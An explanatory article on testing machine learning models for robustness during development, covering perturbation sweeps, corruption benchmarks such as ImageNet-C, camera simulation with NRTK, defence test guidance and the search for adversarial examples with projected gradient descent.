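# Testing whether small input changes break a machine learning model during development

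## What robustness tests measure, and when they are run

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it gives the correct output for most of the examples. The model can be accurate on average and still fail when an input changes a little. For example, it may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify it after slight blurring. Robustness testing measures this sensitivity. The tester makes a controlled change to an input, called a perturbation, that should not change the correct answer, and checks whether the model's output stays correct.

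An image model might flag vehicles in aerial photographs for an operator, who then decides which ones to examine. If haze over a road makes the model miss a truck, the operator may never open that photograph. Developers want to find such failures before anyone depends on the model, and preferably while they can still change its design.

### Why a good test score leaves so much open

Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre funded by the US government, described in a report for defence evaluators. They use the training data to set the model's parameters. They hold back part of it, typically 10 to 20%, as validation data for choosing between candidate models, because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. They use the test data for neither purpose, so the share of correct answers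 on it, called clean accuracy, gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on new inputs.

However, the estimate only covers further inputs from the same source, and two models with the same clean accuracy can behave very differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on unaltered held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Clean accuracy showed no reliable correlation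 with accuracy on the pixelated photographs, so a developer could not have relied on clean scores to find the copy that handled pixelation best.

The training data and the held-out score did not determine which of many different models the training procedure would return. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and they also found it in a larger model with far more pretraining. The figures come from 2020 models and should not be applied to current systems. The reasoning doesn't depend on those figures, because an average over one population of inputs does not determine the average over another.

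### Three questions about one model

An evaluator can first test the vehicle model on photographs that the developers never used but that come from the same aircraft, camera, region and season. MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls performance on such photographs generalization. Measuring it takes a large and varied test set. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. If every photograph was taken at midday in clear weather, the estimate will also be off by an amount that nobody can calculate from the test set.

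To test how a model handles small changes to individual photographs, the evaluator blurs each test frame slightly, turns it by five degrees or adds noise, then runs the model again. The laboratory calls this property robustness to sample uncertainty. The altered frame still shows the truck, so the original label still applies. The evaluator can also compare the model's outputs on the original and altered frames and count flips, the cases where the output changes. However, enough blur removes the truck from the picture and makes the label false, and noise added to pixel values may not match the effects of haze or vibration. Altering a file is much cheaper than flying through haze, but the laboratory advises evaluators to test real disturbances as well where they can.

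Finally, the source of the inputs may change, as when someone fits a different camera or moves the aircraft from farmland to snow. In this case, called distribution shift, the whole population of inputs differs from the one behind the training data. There is usually no matching original for each photograph, and the evaluator needs new labelled data. The size of the change is also hard to state. An angle describes a rotation, but the distance between two collections of photographs needs a statistical measure, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence or one that experts devise for the purpose. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models for detecting eye disease that were identical except for the random seed. The models' confidence scores were almost equally reliable on four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type that was absent from training.

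A model can pass on one of these counts and fail on another, and the four recommendations of MIT Lincoln Laboratory cover all three. Evaluators should:

- build test sets with enough samples and enough variety;
- keep the test data out of the design process;
- measure performance under small perturbations, both random and worst-case;
- measure it again on data from shifted sources.

The laboratory supports this advice with research literature and schematic graphs. It reports no trials on defence systems, so it gives no figures for how much trouble each step prevents.

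### Two meanings of robustness

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, notes that different technical communities use "robustness" in two ways. Some call a model robust if small changes in the input do not alter the output much, while others call it robust if its worst performance is still acceptable. The department's own glossary gives only the second meaning.

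A model can be insensitive to small input changes and still be wrong. A model that answers "no vehicle" to every photograph gives the same answer however much the image is blurred, but it misses every truck. More realistically, a model might work well on roads but never detect white trucks on snow, blurred or not. A tester who counts how often blur changes the answer will not find this failure, because the wrong answer stays the same.

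Suppose another model marks the position of each vehicle, and a small amount of noise makes the mark move 15 metres, from the cab of a truck to the end of its trailer. The model is sensitive, but its worst case is acceptable if the mark always lands somewhere on the truck and the operator only needs to find the truck.

A model is brittle if tiny changes in its input cause sharp changes in its output. Brittleness undermines the usual way of testing machinery. Engineers test an aircraft at chosen speeds and altitudes and interpolate between them, and they know from physics where to expect abrupt changes in its behaviour, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out that no theory predicts where such changes will occur in most machine learning models, so a model may fail between two test points that it passed. The department therefore expects testers to characterise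 average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods.

An adversarial search, which looks for the most damaging change within a limit, can rank models differently from a test that samples noise at random. A damaging change may exist very close to an image and yet be so specific that random noise almost never produces it. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates this with two data points that are equally robust to changes that occur by chance, even though one lies much closer to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes.

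All these uses need a statement of which input changes count and how much loss is tolerable. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of robustness, which requires performance to stay within an acceptable tolerance under specified input changes. A tester can check the claim "this model loses at most five points of accuracy under 3 pixels of blur", but "this model is robust" is too incomplete to check.

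In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe a test procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. It requires a limit on how far the model's results may deviate, set before the test begins. An engineer then runs the model on the original test set and on a perturbed copy, and compares the results. If the deviation is within the limit, the model passes. If it is slightly over, the engineer can lower the intensity of the perturbation until the model passes, which shows how much perturbation it can tolerate. If it is far over, the engineer stops and reports the failure.

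### Reading a robustness curve

An engineer who repeats the test at many intensities, and plots performance against the size of the perturbation, gets a robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves for worst-case tests, to replace scores at a single size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, state the definition exactly. For a classifier $f$, a distance $d$ between inputs, and a randomly drawn input $x$ with correct label $y$:

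$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

$R(\varepsilon)$ is the share of inputs for which at least one change no larger than $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals the ordinary error rate. It never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change. A curve for random changes, by contrast, shows the average error at each size, and it may rise and then fall. For example, a model may make more errors with a 45-degree rotation than with a 90-degree one.

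Suppose two versions of the vehicle model have these (invented) accuracies under blur:

| Blur width in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 93% | 84% | 62% | 40% |
| Version B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 83% | 75% |

A scores higher than B at 1 pixel of blur but lower at 2 pixels. If the points are joined by straight lines, the curves cross at about 1.4 pixels. If the operator needs at least 80%, A is usable up to about 2.2 pixels and B up to about 3.4. MIT Lincoln Laboratory would choose B, since it advises evaluators to prioritise models that tolerate larger perturbations before they drop below the required level, even if they do somewhat worse on clean data.

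I think that advice needs one more number, which is how often blur occurs.

If every photograph is either sharp or blurred by 3 pixels, A still gets more right overall until more than 16% are blurred. Below that share, the choice depends on whether missing a truck is worse in a blurred photograph than in a sharp one.

The error curves of real models can also cross as the perturbation size grows. Risse and colleagues compared four training methods meant to make models resist worst-case changes, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. When the attack could shift each colour value by one step out of 255, the model from adversarial training (training on deliberately damaging examples) had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At eight steps it had the highest, 92%, while a model with 43% error at one step had the lowest, 73%. The networks were small, and the true errors may be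 higher because an attack can miss a damaging change. Testing at one perturbation size cannot reveal such a reversal, yet 12 of 22 papers on the subject from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results at only one size.

### Who runs the tests, and when

In defence work the developer is often a contractor, a government laboratory or a team inside the government. An independent evaluator sets the requirements and checks the delivered model on data the developer has not seen. The operator uses the model and monitors its performance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wants the evaluator kept separate because developers build towards whatever the evaluator scores. If the main score is accuracy on a known test set, a model that has memorised the set may score higher than one that works in the field. The evaluator can prevent this by using a fresh test set each round, handing over inputs without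 labels and scoring the returned answers, or running the delivered model in-house. In the Confiance.ai procedure, by contrast, the engineer who works on the algorithm runs the perturbation tests.

The Department of Defense describes testing across early development, detailed design and the period after fielding. Developmental testing guides the design and exposes risks before realistic trials. In early development, the team collects data and chooses a type of model, and testers can already try rough prototypes. If a prototype fails under blur, the team can collect blurred photographs or consider another type of model while either change is still easy. Testers also compare the training data with the test data. A good score on test data too similar to the training data is little evidence of how the model will handle new conditions, but if the two sets differ too much, the model may fail without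 anyone learning much from it.

During detailed design, the team trains and retrains the model. Testers assess the model by itself, then inside the complete system, where other components may catch its errors or make them worse. After the system is fielded, changing seasons, aging cameras and software updates can invalidate earlier results, so the department wants test teams and their tools to stay in place. The tools also need maintenance, but of 28 open-source robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined in January 2026, only five had received code changes in the previous 180 days. An inactive tool may still run, but its users cannot count on it being updated for new software or new attacks.

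The operator matters to the tests as well as to the final use. The Department of Defense uses the term "human-machine teaming" when a person works with an AI system in ways that go beyond the established use of a machine as a tool. An operator who only checks flagged photographs is using a tool. If the operator and the model divide an area between them and shift the boundary as the workload changes, they are closer to a team, and the operator has to judge when to rely on the model. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), describes the department's models and measures of teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

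People who test models for robustness hold five views of what to test. Some apply the disturbances that a model will probably meet in use. Some search for the most damaging change within a set limit, or prove that no change within that limit does damage. Others collect real data from new places, times and sensors. A fourth group checks whether outputs follow rules about how they should respond to changes in the input, and a fifth evaluates the model together with the person using it. They disagree about whether artificial changes predict performance on real data, whether early results hold for the finished model, and whether people work better with a more stable model.

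## Testing against the disturbances a model is expected to meet

Testers check models against noise, blur, weather, compression and sensor faults because these disturbances will occur in use. A camera on an aircraft vibrates on every flight, whereas an adversary searching for the most damaging change may never appear. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) points out that speech researchers pay more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to adversarial audio, because those disturbances are always present and nobody has solved them.

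The tests are also inexpensive, and they help developers find the cause of a failure. On a real road, haze, poor light and vibration can occur together, and any of them could make the model miss a truck. If a tester adds only haze to the images and the model fails, the developers know to collect hazy training photographs before they pay for a steadier camera mount.

### One test from start to finish

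The tester first lists the disturbances the model is likely to meet in use. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), Kitware's open-source software for altering test images, includes such a list. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches vibration, fog, raindrops on the lens, poor focus and several other hazards to functions that simulate them. It also lists shadows, clouds and dirt on the lens, but with no matching functions. A tester who starts from the available functions will leave these out, so it is safer to write the list before opening the software.

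Each disturbance then needs a range, in physical units if possible. NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk* describes vibration by the typical angle it swings the camera, and image scale by the metres of ground each pixel covers. Suppose the vehicle model's camera is 1,200 metres from the road and each pixel covers 3 centimetres. A vibration of 50 microradians (millionths of a radian) shifts the view by 1,200 × 0.00005 = 0.06 metres, or 2 pixels. If engineers have measured 20 to 70 microradians on this aircraft, the test should cover blur from about 0.8 to 2.8 pixels and somewhat beyond that range.

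Some settings have no unit. NRTK's haze function takes a "factor", and a factor of 1.5 cannot be converted to metres of visibility until someone matches the simulated photographs to real ones.

The tester also has to check that the labels are still correct at the top of each range. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses a standard set of corrupted photographs with five levels of severity, leaves out the strongest level because it often hides the object. A simple way to do this check is to show people a sample of the most heavily altered frames, without the originals, and ask them to find the truck. Levels at which they fail should not count against the model, but they should still go in the test report because the operator will face the same useless pictures.

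Running the model across the whole range is called a parameter sweep. RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, worked through one in April 2026 with a small object detector and an aerial photograph in which it had found 23 people and vehicles. Their score drops when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. They first ran the haze function at zero strength, a quick check for mistakes in the test code, and got a score of exactly 1.0, as expected for an unchanged image. Over 30 levels of haze, the score then fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. The detector lost small objects first. Simulated raindrops gave a more jagged curve because their position mattered as well as their number, so they advise repeating that test with several random seeds.

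The example is a demonstration on one photograph, and it compares the detector with its own output on the clear image. If the detector missed a truck in the clear image, missing it again in haze did not count as an error. A proper test needs human labels and many photographs, but it takes little computing time. The detector took about 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, so 2,000 photographs at 30 levels would take about an hour, plus the time to alter them.

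Finally, the tester plots the curve and finds where it crosses the required level. That level depends on the job. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* gives the example of a 2% drop in detection accuracy, which may be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats. In the previous section's invented blur table, version A stayed above 80% up to about 2.2 pixels and version B up to about 3.4. If blur width there means the standard deviation of the blur, A tolerates about 55 microradians of vibration on this aircraft and B about 85. At a measured 70 microradians, only A needs a steadier mount.

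These crossing points are also uncertain. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A's curve is steep where it crosses 80%, so this error moves its crossing by only about 0.1 pixels. B's curve is flatter there, so its crossing could be off by 0.3 pixels. If accuracy drops sharply between two neighbouring levels, the tester should add levels between them, because the safe limit could lie anywhere in the gap.

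### Counting the images that changed

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, and it hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 photographs right before blurring and 870 after:

| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before blur | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| Wrong before blur | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Blurring the photographs made the model get 70 wrong that it had previously got right, and it corrected 20 earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, but correctness changed for 90 photographs, or 9%. More answers may have changed, because the model may have given a different wrong answer for some of the 60 photographs it got wrong both times.

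Because the same photographs appear in both runs, the confidence interval should use the pairs. With 70 losses and 20 gains among 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is

$$\frac{70-20}{1000} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{70+20-\frac{(70-20)^2}{1000}}}{1000} = 0.05 \pm 0.018$$

or 3.2 to 6.8 points. Someone who treated the two runs as separate samples would get 2.3 to 7.7 points, a wider interval, because that calculation ignores the fact that a photograph which is hard when sharp is usually hard when blurred. The share of cases with changed correctness, 9%, has an interval of about 7.2 to 10.8%.

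Both intervals assume that the photographs are independent. Ten consecutive frames of the same truck are closer to one observation than to ten, so if the test set contains such frames, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. The tester can estimate it by resampling whole flights instead of single frames.

The 70 lost photographs are worth looking at one by one because they may reveal a pattern that the 5-point fall doesn't. For example, most of them might show small trucks near the edge of the frame.

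### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

An engineer testing a model for one aircraft can measure that aircraft's vibration, but researchers comparing image models in general need a common set of disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich published two such sets in 2019, both made from ImageNet's validation photographs.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs: three of noise, four of blur, four of weather and lighting, and four digital ones such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the set is meant to measure how models cope with disturbances they have not seen.

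Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

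Suppose a model's error rates at the five levels are 20, 25, 35, 45 and 55%, and the baseline's are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The sums are 180 and 300, so the corruption error is 180/300, or 0.60. The model makes 60% as many errors as the baseline under this corruption. The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

A low ratio may only mean that the model already made fewer errors on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error from every term before dividing. If the model in the example has a clean error of 15% and the baseline 35%, the sums become 105 and 125. The ratio rises to 0.84 because most of the model's advantage came from its lower clean error.

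ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. But its relative score was 105.0%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better networks had barely improved robustness beyond the gains in clean accuracy. Some designs did better on both corruption measures. ResNeXt-50 had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50 (22.9%), but its mean corruption error was 68.2% and its relative score 88.6%.

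ImageNet-P tests for flips under much smaller changes. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture might slide sideways by one pixel at a time or tilt slightly. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j) \ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

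The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Noise frames have no natural order, so the answer for each is compared with the answer for the clean photograph instead. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When the picture's scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps, or nearly five times in 30 steps.

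The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct, so it measures something different from ImageNet-C, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, adding batch normalisation, a standard training aid, to an older network made it better on corrupted photographs but less stable on the sequences.

Averaging over 15 corruptions also requires choosing how to weight them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each disturbance occurs in the real world, but the benchmark score counts snow, fog and JPEG compression equally. For a model used on an aircraft that flies over desert, the 15 separate scores are more useful than the mean.

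### Simulating the camera and altering the scene

NRTK is meant to relate image disturbances to a particular lens and sensor, which the severity levels of ImageNet-C do not do. It uses pyBSM, an open-source library that models how light travels to a sensor and how the sensor turns it into an image. The user enters properties such as focal length, aperture, pixel spacing and the share of incoming light that the sensor converts into signal, and NRTK calculates how an existing photograph would have looked if taken with that equipment. It can add effects that arise before the light reaches the sensor, inside the sensor, or afterwards, such as those of compression.

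Simulation lets developers test how a model would work with a camera before buying it. RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest asking whether a model would still work with an 8-bit sensor instead of a 16-bit one, or how much vibration it can tolerate before the aircraft needs stabilising hardware. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the work on NRTK, which reached version 1.0 in April 2026.

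A physical model can still match real pictures poorly. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the developers had verified that the code calculates correctly, but were still comparing its output with real degraded photographs. It calls the results "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification, for precise predictions or as the only validation of a model. It recommends NRTK for early screening and for comparing models.

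One reported weakness of NRTK is that it applies disturbances in sequence, while in reality haze, vibration and sensor noise act together. Tests of single disturbances can also miss failures that only appear in combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three disturbances with six levels each, including zero, give 216 tests, of which 125 involve all three disturbances at once.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the tests with one or two disturbances and estimates the rest. If disturbances acted independently, multiplying the accuracies under each one would give the accuracy under all of them together, so 90, 80 and 70% would give about 50%. This works only if clean accuracy is close to 100%. If clean accuracy is 90%, multiplying would give 81% for two harmless disturbances, although the true figure would still be 90%. Since disturbances often interact,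 *TestifAI* trains a second model on the results with one and two disturbances to predict the results with three and four. On four image tasks and one language task, its estimate of overall robustness was off by less than 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer model runs. An overall estimate can be accurate while the estimate for one dangerous combination is badly wrong, so it makes sense to test the most important combinations directly.

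All these methods alter an existing photograph. That works well enough for sensor noise or compression, which act on the recorded image. It works less well for changes in the scene. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and a truck may come out from behind a tree, but the original photograph doesn't show what was behind the tree. Even simulating haze requires an estimate of the distance to each object, because haze hides far objects more than near ones.

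Testers can alter the scene itself by dirtying the lens, waiting for fog, or rendering the scene again by computer. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) renders scenes with neural radiance fields, models that learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can then produce views of it from new positions. It applies the method to an underwater vehicle inspecting a wall and a drone inspecting vehicles, because turbulence can push either machine out of position.

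When the model also controls the vehicle, its errors affect the next image it receives, an effect that stored photographs cannot reproduce. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), camera disturbances often made the vehicle steer abruptly, so even a small average error could lead to unstable driving. Disturbances to LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, mostly reduced detection quality gradually.

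### When the test resembles the training

Many developers train on altered copies of their photographs, a practice called data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule forbids training on the 15 test corruptions but allows other alterations, some of which look much like the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph. The training did not include motion blur, but overlaid copies look blurred, and these models did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean photographs. Training with colour changes gave no such gain.

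Mintun and colleagues then measured the resemblance. They pass images through a trained network and record how an alteration shifts the numbers in its last hidden layer, on average over many images. Call this shift $f(a)$ for a training alteration $a$ and $f(c)$ for a test corruption $c$. The distance between a training method and a type of corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \big\|$$

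where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, and $\mathbb{E}[f(c)]$ is the average shift for that corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, error on a type of noise stayed low until that noise had almost vanished from the training mixture. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

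If resemblance explains the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To build ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary model would make about as many errors as it does on ImageNet-C. In the table below, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training photographs. The other methods apply broader mixtures of changes.

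| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

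On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix appear to perform equally well. On the new set, Patch Gaussian loses most of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. The new scores also depend on a few corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score almost the same as ordinary training.

Still, every method in the table kept some advantage, and the broader ones generally kept more. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as more training data or a different architecture, and found no consistent loss. A small transformer did better on the new set, where its error rate was 41.1% instead of 44.5%. So the results do not show that all progress on ImageNet-C was an artefact of the benchmark.

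The objection also matters less to a tester with a definite list of disturbances. If the aircraft will meet haze, the developers should train on something that resembles haze, and a good score in haze is the result they want. In the driving tests described above, training on perturbed data helped with real glare, raindrops and blocked views, though those tests don't settle how far such gains carry over to real data in general. The overlap becomes misleading when someone uses the score to claim robustness to disturbances that are not on the list.

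To support that wider claim, developers have to hold back whole types of corruption, just as they hold back test photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for use during development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the original 15 to serve this purpose. Researchers now often use several sets together. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests image classifiers on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC (12 corruptions that take three-dimensional structure into account) and a corrupted version of a newer collection of photographs. Using several sets is an improvement, but only until developers start choosing their methods by the scores on all four, because then none of them is held back.

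### Results from 2025 and 2026

Strong corruption still causes many errors in small image classifiers. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, that discard some image information during processing to save computation. With the standard discarding method and the most severe corruption, they correctly classified an average of 50.3% and 47.3% of photographs on ImageNet-C-bar, and 42.2% and 41.5% on ImageNet-3DCC. Accuracy varied widely with the type of corruption. DeiT-S got 66.4% right under one kind of noise but only 15.5% under bit errors, which damage the image file. Discarding the information later in the network raised the four averages by 0.65 to 1.45 percentage points. Both models are small versions of older designs, so these results are weak evidence of how the best available models would perform.

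Larger models can do much better, at least on some disturbances. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image model from Meta, trained on unlabeled photographs, and reports that it was the most robust of the models compared on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapts it to find doctored areas in photographs. The adapted model's score, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 under the strongest noise. For CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, *SwordBench* found visible losses from one kind of noise at severity 3 and from a similar kind only at severity 4.

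Researchers have also applied corruption error to models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruptions, most at three levels. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mean corruption error on one set of questions, 62.9%, and InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest on a harder set, 85.0%. Neither number can be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7% in 2019, because the baseline, corruptions and task all differ. Such models can also answer some questions from the text alone, so blurring the picture does not harm those answers. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore adds a measure that compares each model's losses with how much the picture had helped it, which ranks the models differently.

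Hendrycks and Dietterich found that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted photographs. The link seems weaker for models that combine images and text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions in which accuracy and robustness were weakly correlated. It also cites a comparison of 84 versions of CLIP in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image encoder. A team that expects a lot of vibration, which blurs images, would benefit from testing several designs at a range of blur levels before choosing one.

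## Searching for the worst case and proving limits on it

A team that tests a model at several levels of haze or vibration learns how it performs at those levels, but a brittle model may still fail between them. The Department of Defense explains that ordinary experimental designs do not account for such failures because they assume that the response changes continuously and use the scatter at the tested points to estimate the error of interpolating between those points. These designs tend to make a brittle model look more predictable than it is, and they miss its worst failures, which may occur anywhere in the operating range, not only at its edges.

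The worst case can matter even if nobody attacks the model. Suppose the vehicle model fails under one combination of sun angle, haze and camera tilt that makes up 0.1% of the conditions it will meet. A test at 1,000 randomly chosen conditions has a 37% chance of missing that combination, but a fleet that takes 50,000 photographs a day will meet it about 50 times daily.

The department therefore recommends adding tests that search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the model's confidence drops as the sun gets lower, the next test lowers the sun further. The department notes that the tools for this rely on an accredited simulator. A search can find failures caused by flaws in the simulator as easily as failures caused by flaws in the model, so testers should check any failure against real photographs where they can.

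A worst-case result also doesn't depend on how often each input change occurs, while an average does. If a model stays correct under every change up to some limit, the team doesn't have to estimate those frequencies.

### Adversarial examples

Most research on worst-case testing searches over pixel values rather than physical conditions such as sun angle. Much of it goes back to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a classifier give a wrong label. The changes they found were too small for people to notice. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Many of the altered photographs also fooled other networks, including some trained on different photographs.

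*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) proposes that small input changes can break a model because their effects add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, then moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If each value moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.015. The first shift is 388 times as large as the second, which is why adding random noise almost never produces an adversarial example.

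### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

To find such a change, the tester has to solve a maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets worse, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The expression $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ each colour value can change by up to eight of its 255 steps.

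Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent for this search. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which tells for each input value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
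4. Bring any value that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, often dozens of times, and record a failure if the model gives a wrong answer.

Steps 2 to 4 in one formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, are

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It calculates two intermediate values and a score, and answers "truck" if the score is above zero:

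$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

For the input (0.6, 0.4), which shows a truck, $h_1$ is 1.0, $h_2$ is 0.2 and the score is 0.5. The limit is 0.3 and the step is 0.2. Near this input, changing $x_1$ changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, so the score stays the same, but lowering $x_2$ lowers the score. The first step lowers $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces the score to 0.1, and the answer is still correct. The second step would lower $x_2$ to 0, which is more than 0.3 from its original value, so the projection brings it back to 0.1. The score is now −0.1, and the network no longer detects the truck.

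Madry and colleagues also used this search to find the damaging examples for adversarial training.

### How a weak search overstates robustness

A tester who stopped after one step would have reported that the toy network withstands changes of 0.3. A search can miss changes that break the model, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the model's true worst-case accuracy.

Some models also block the search without being any safer. Suppose a developer rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before they enter the toy network. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. But the input (0.6, 0.1) still gives a score of −0.1.

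Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on it, of which they broke six completely and one partly. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the three forms they identified: gradients that a step such as rounding destroys, gradients that vary because the model contains randomness, and gradients that shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. It also lists their remedies, which include calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and averaging over many runs when the model contains randomness.

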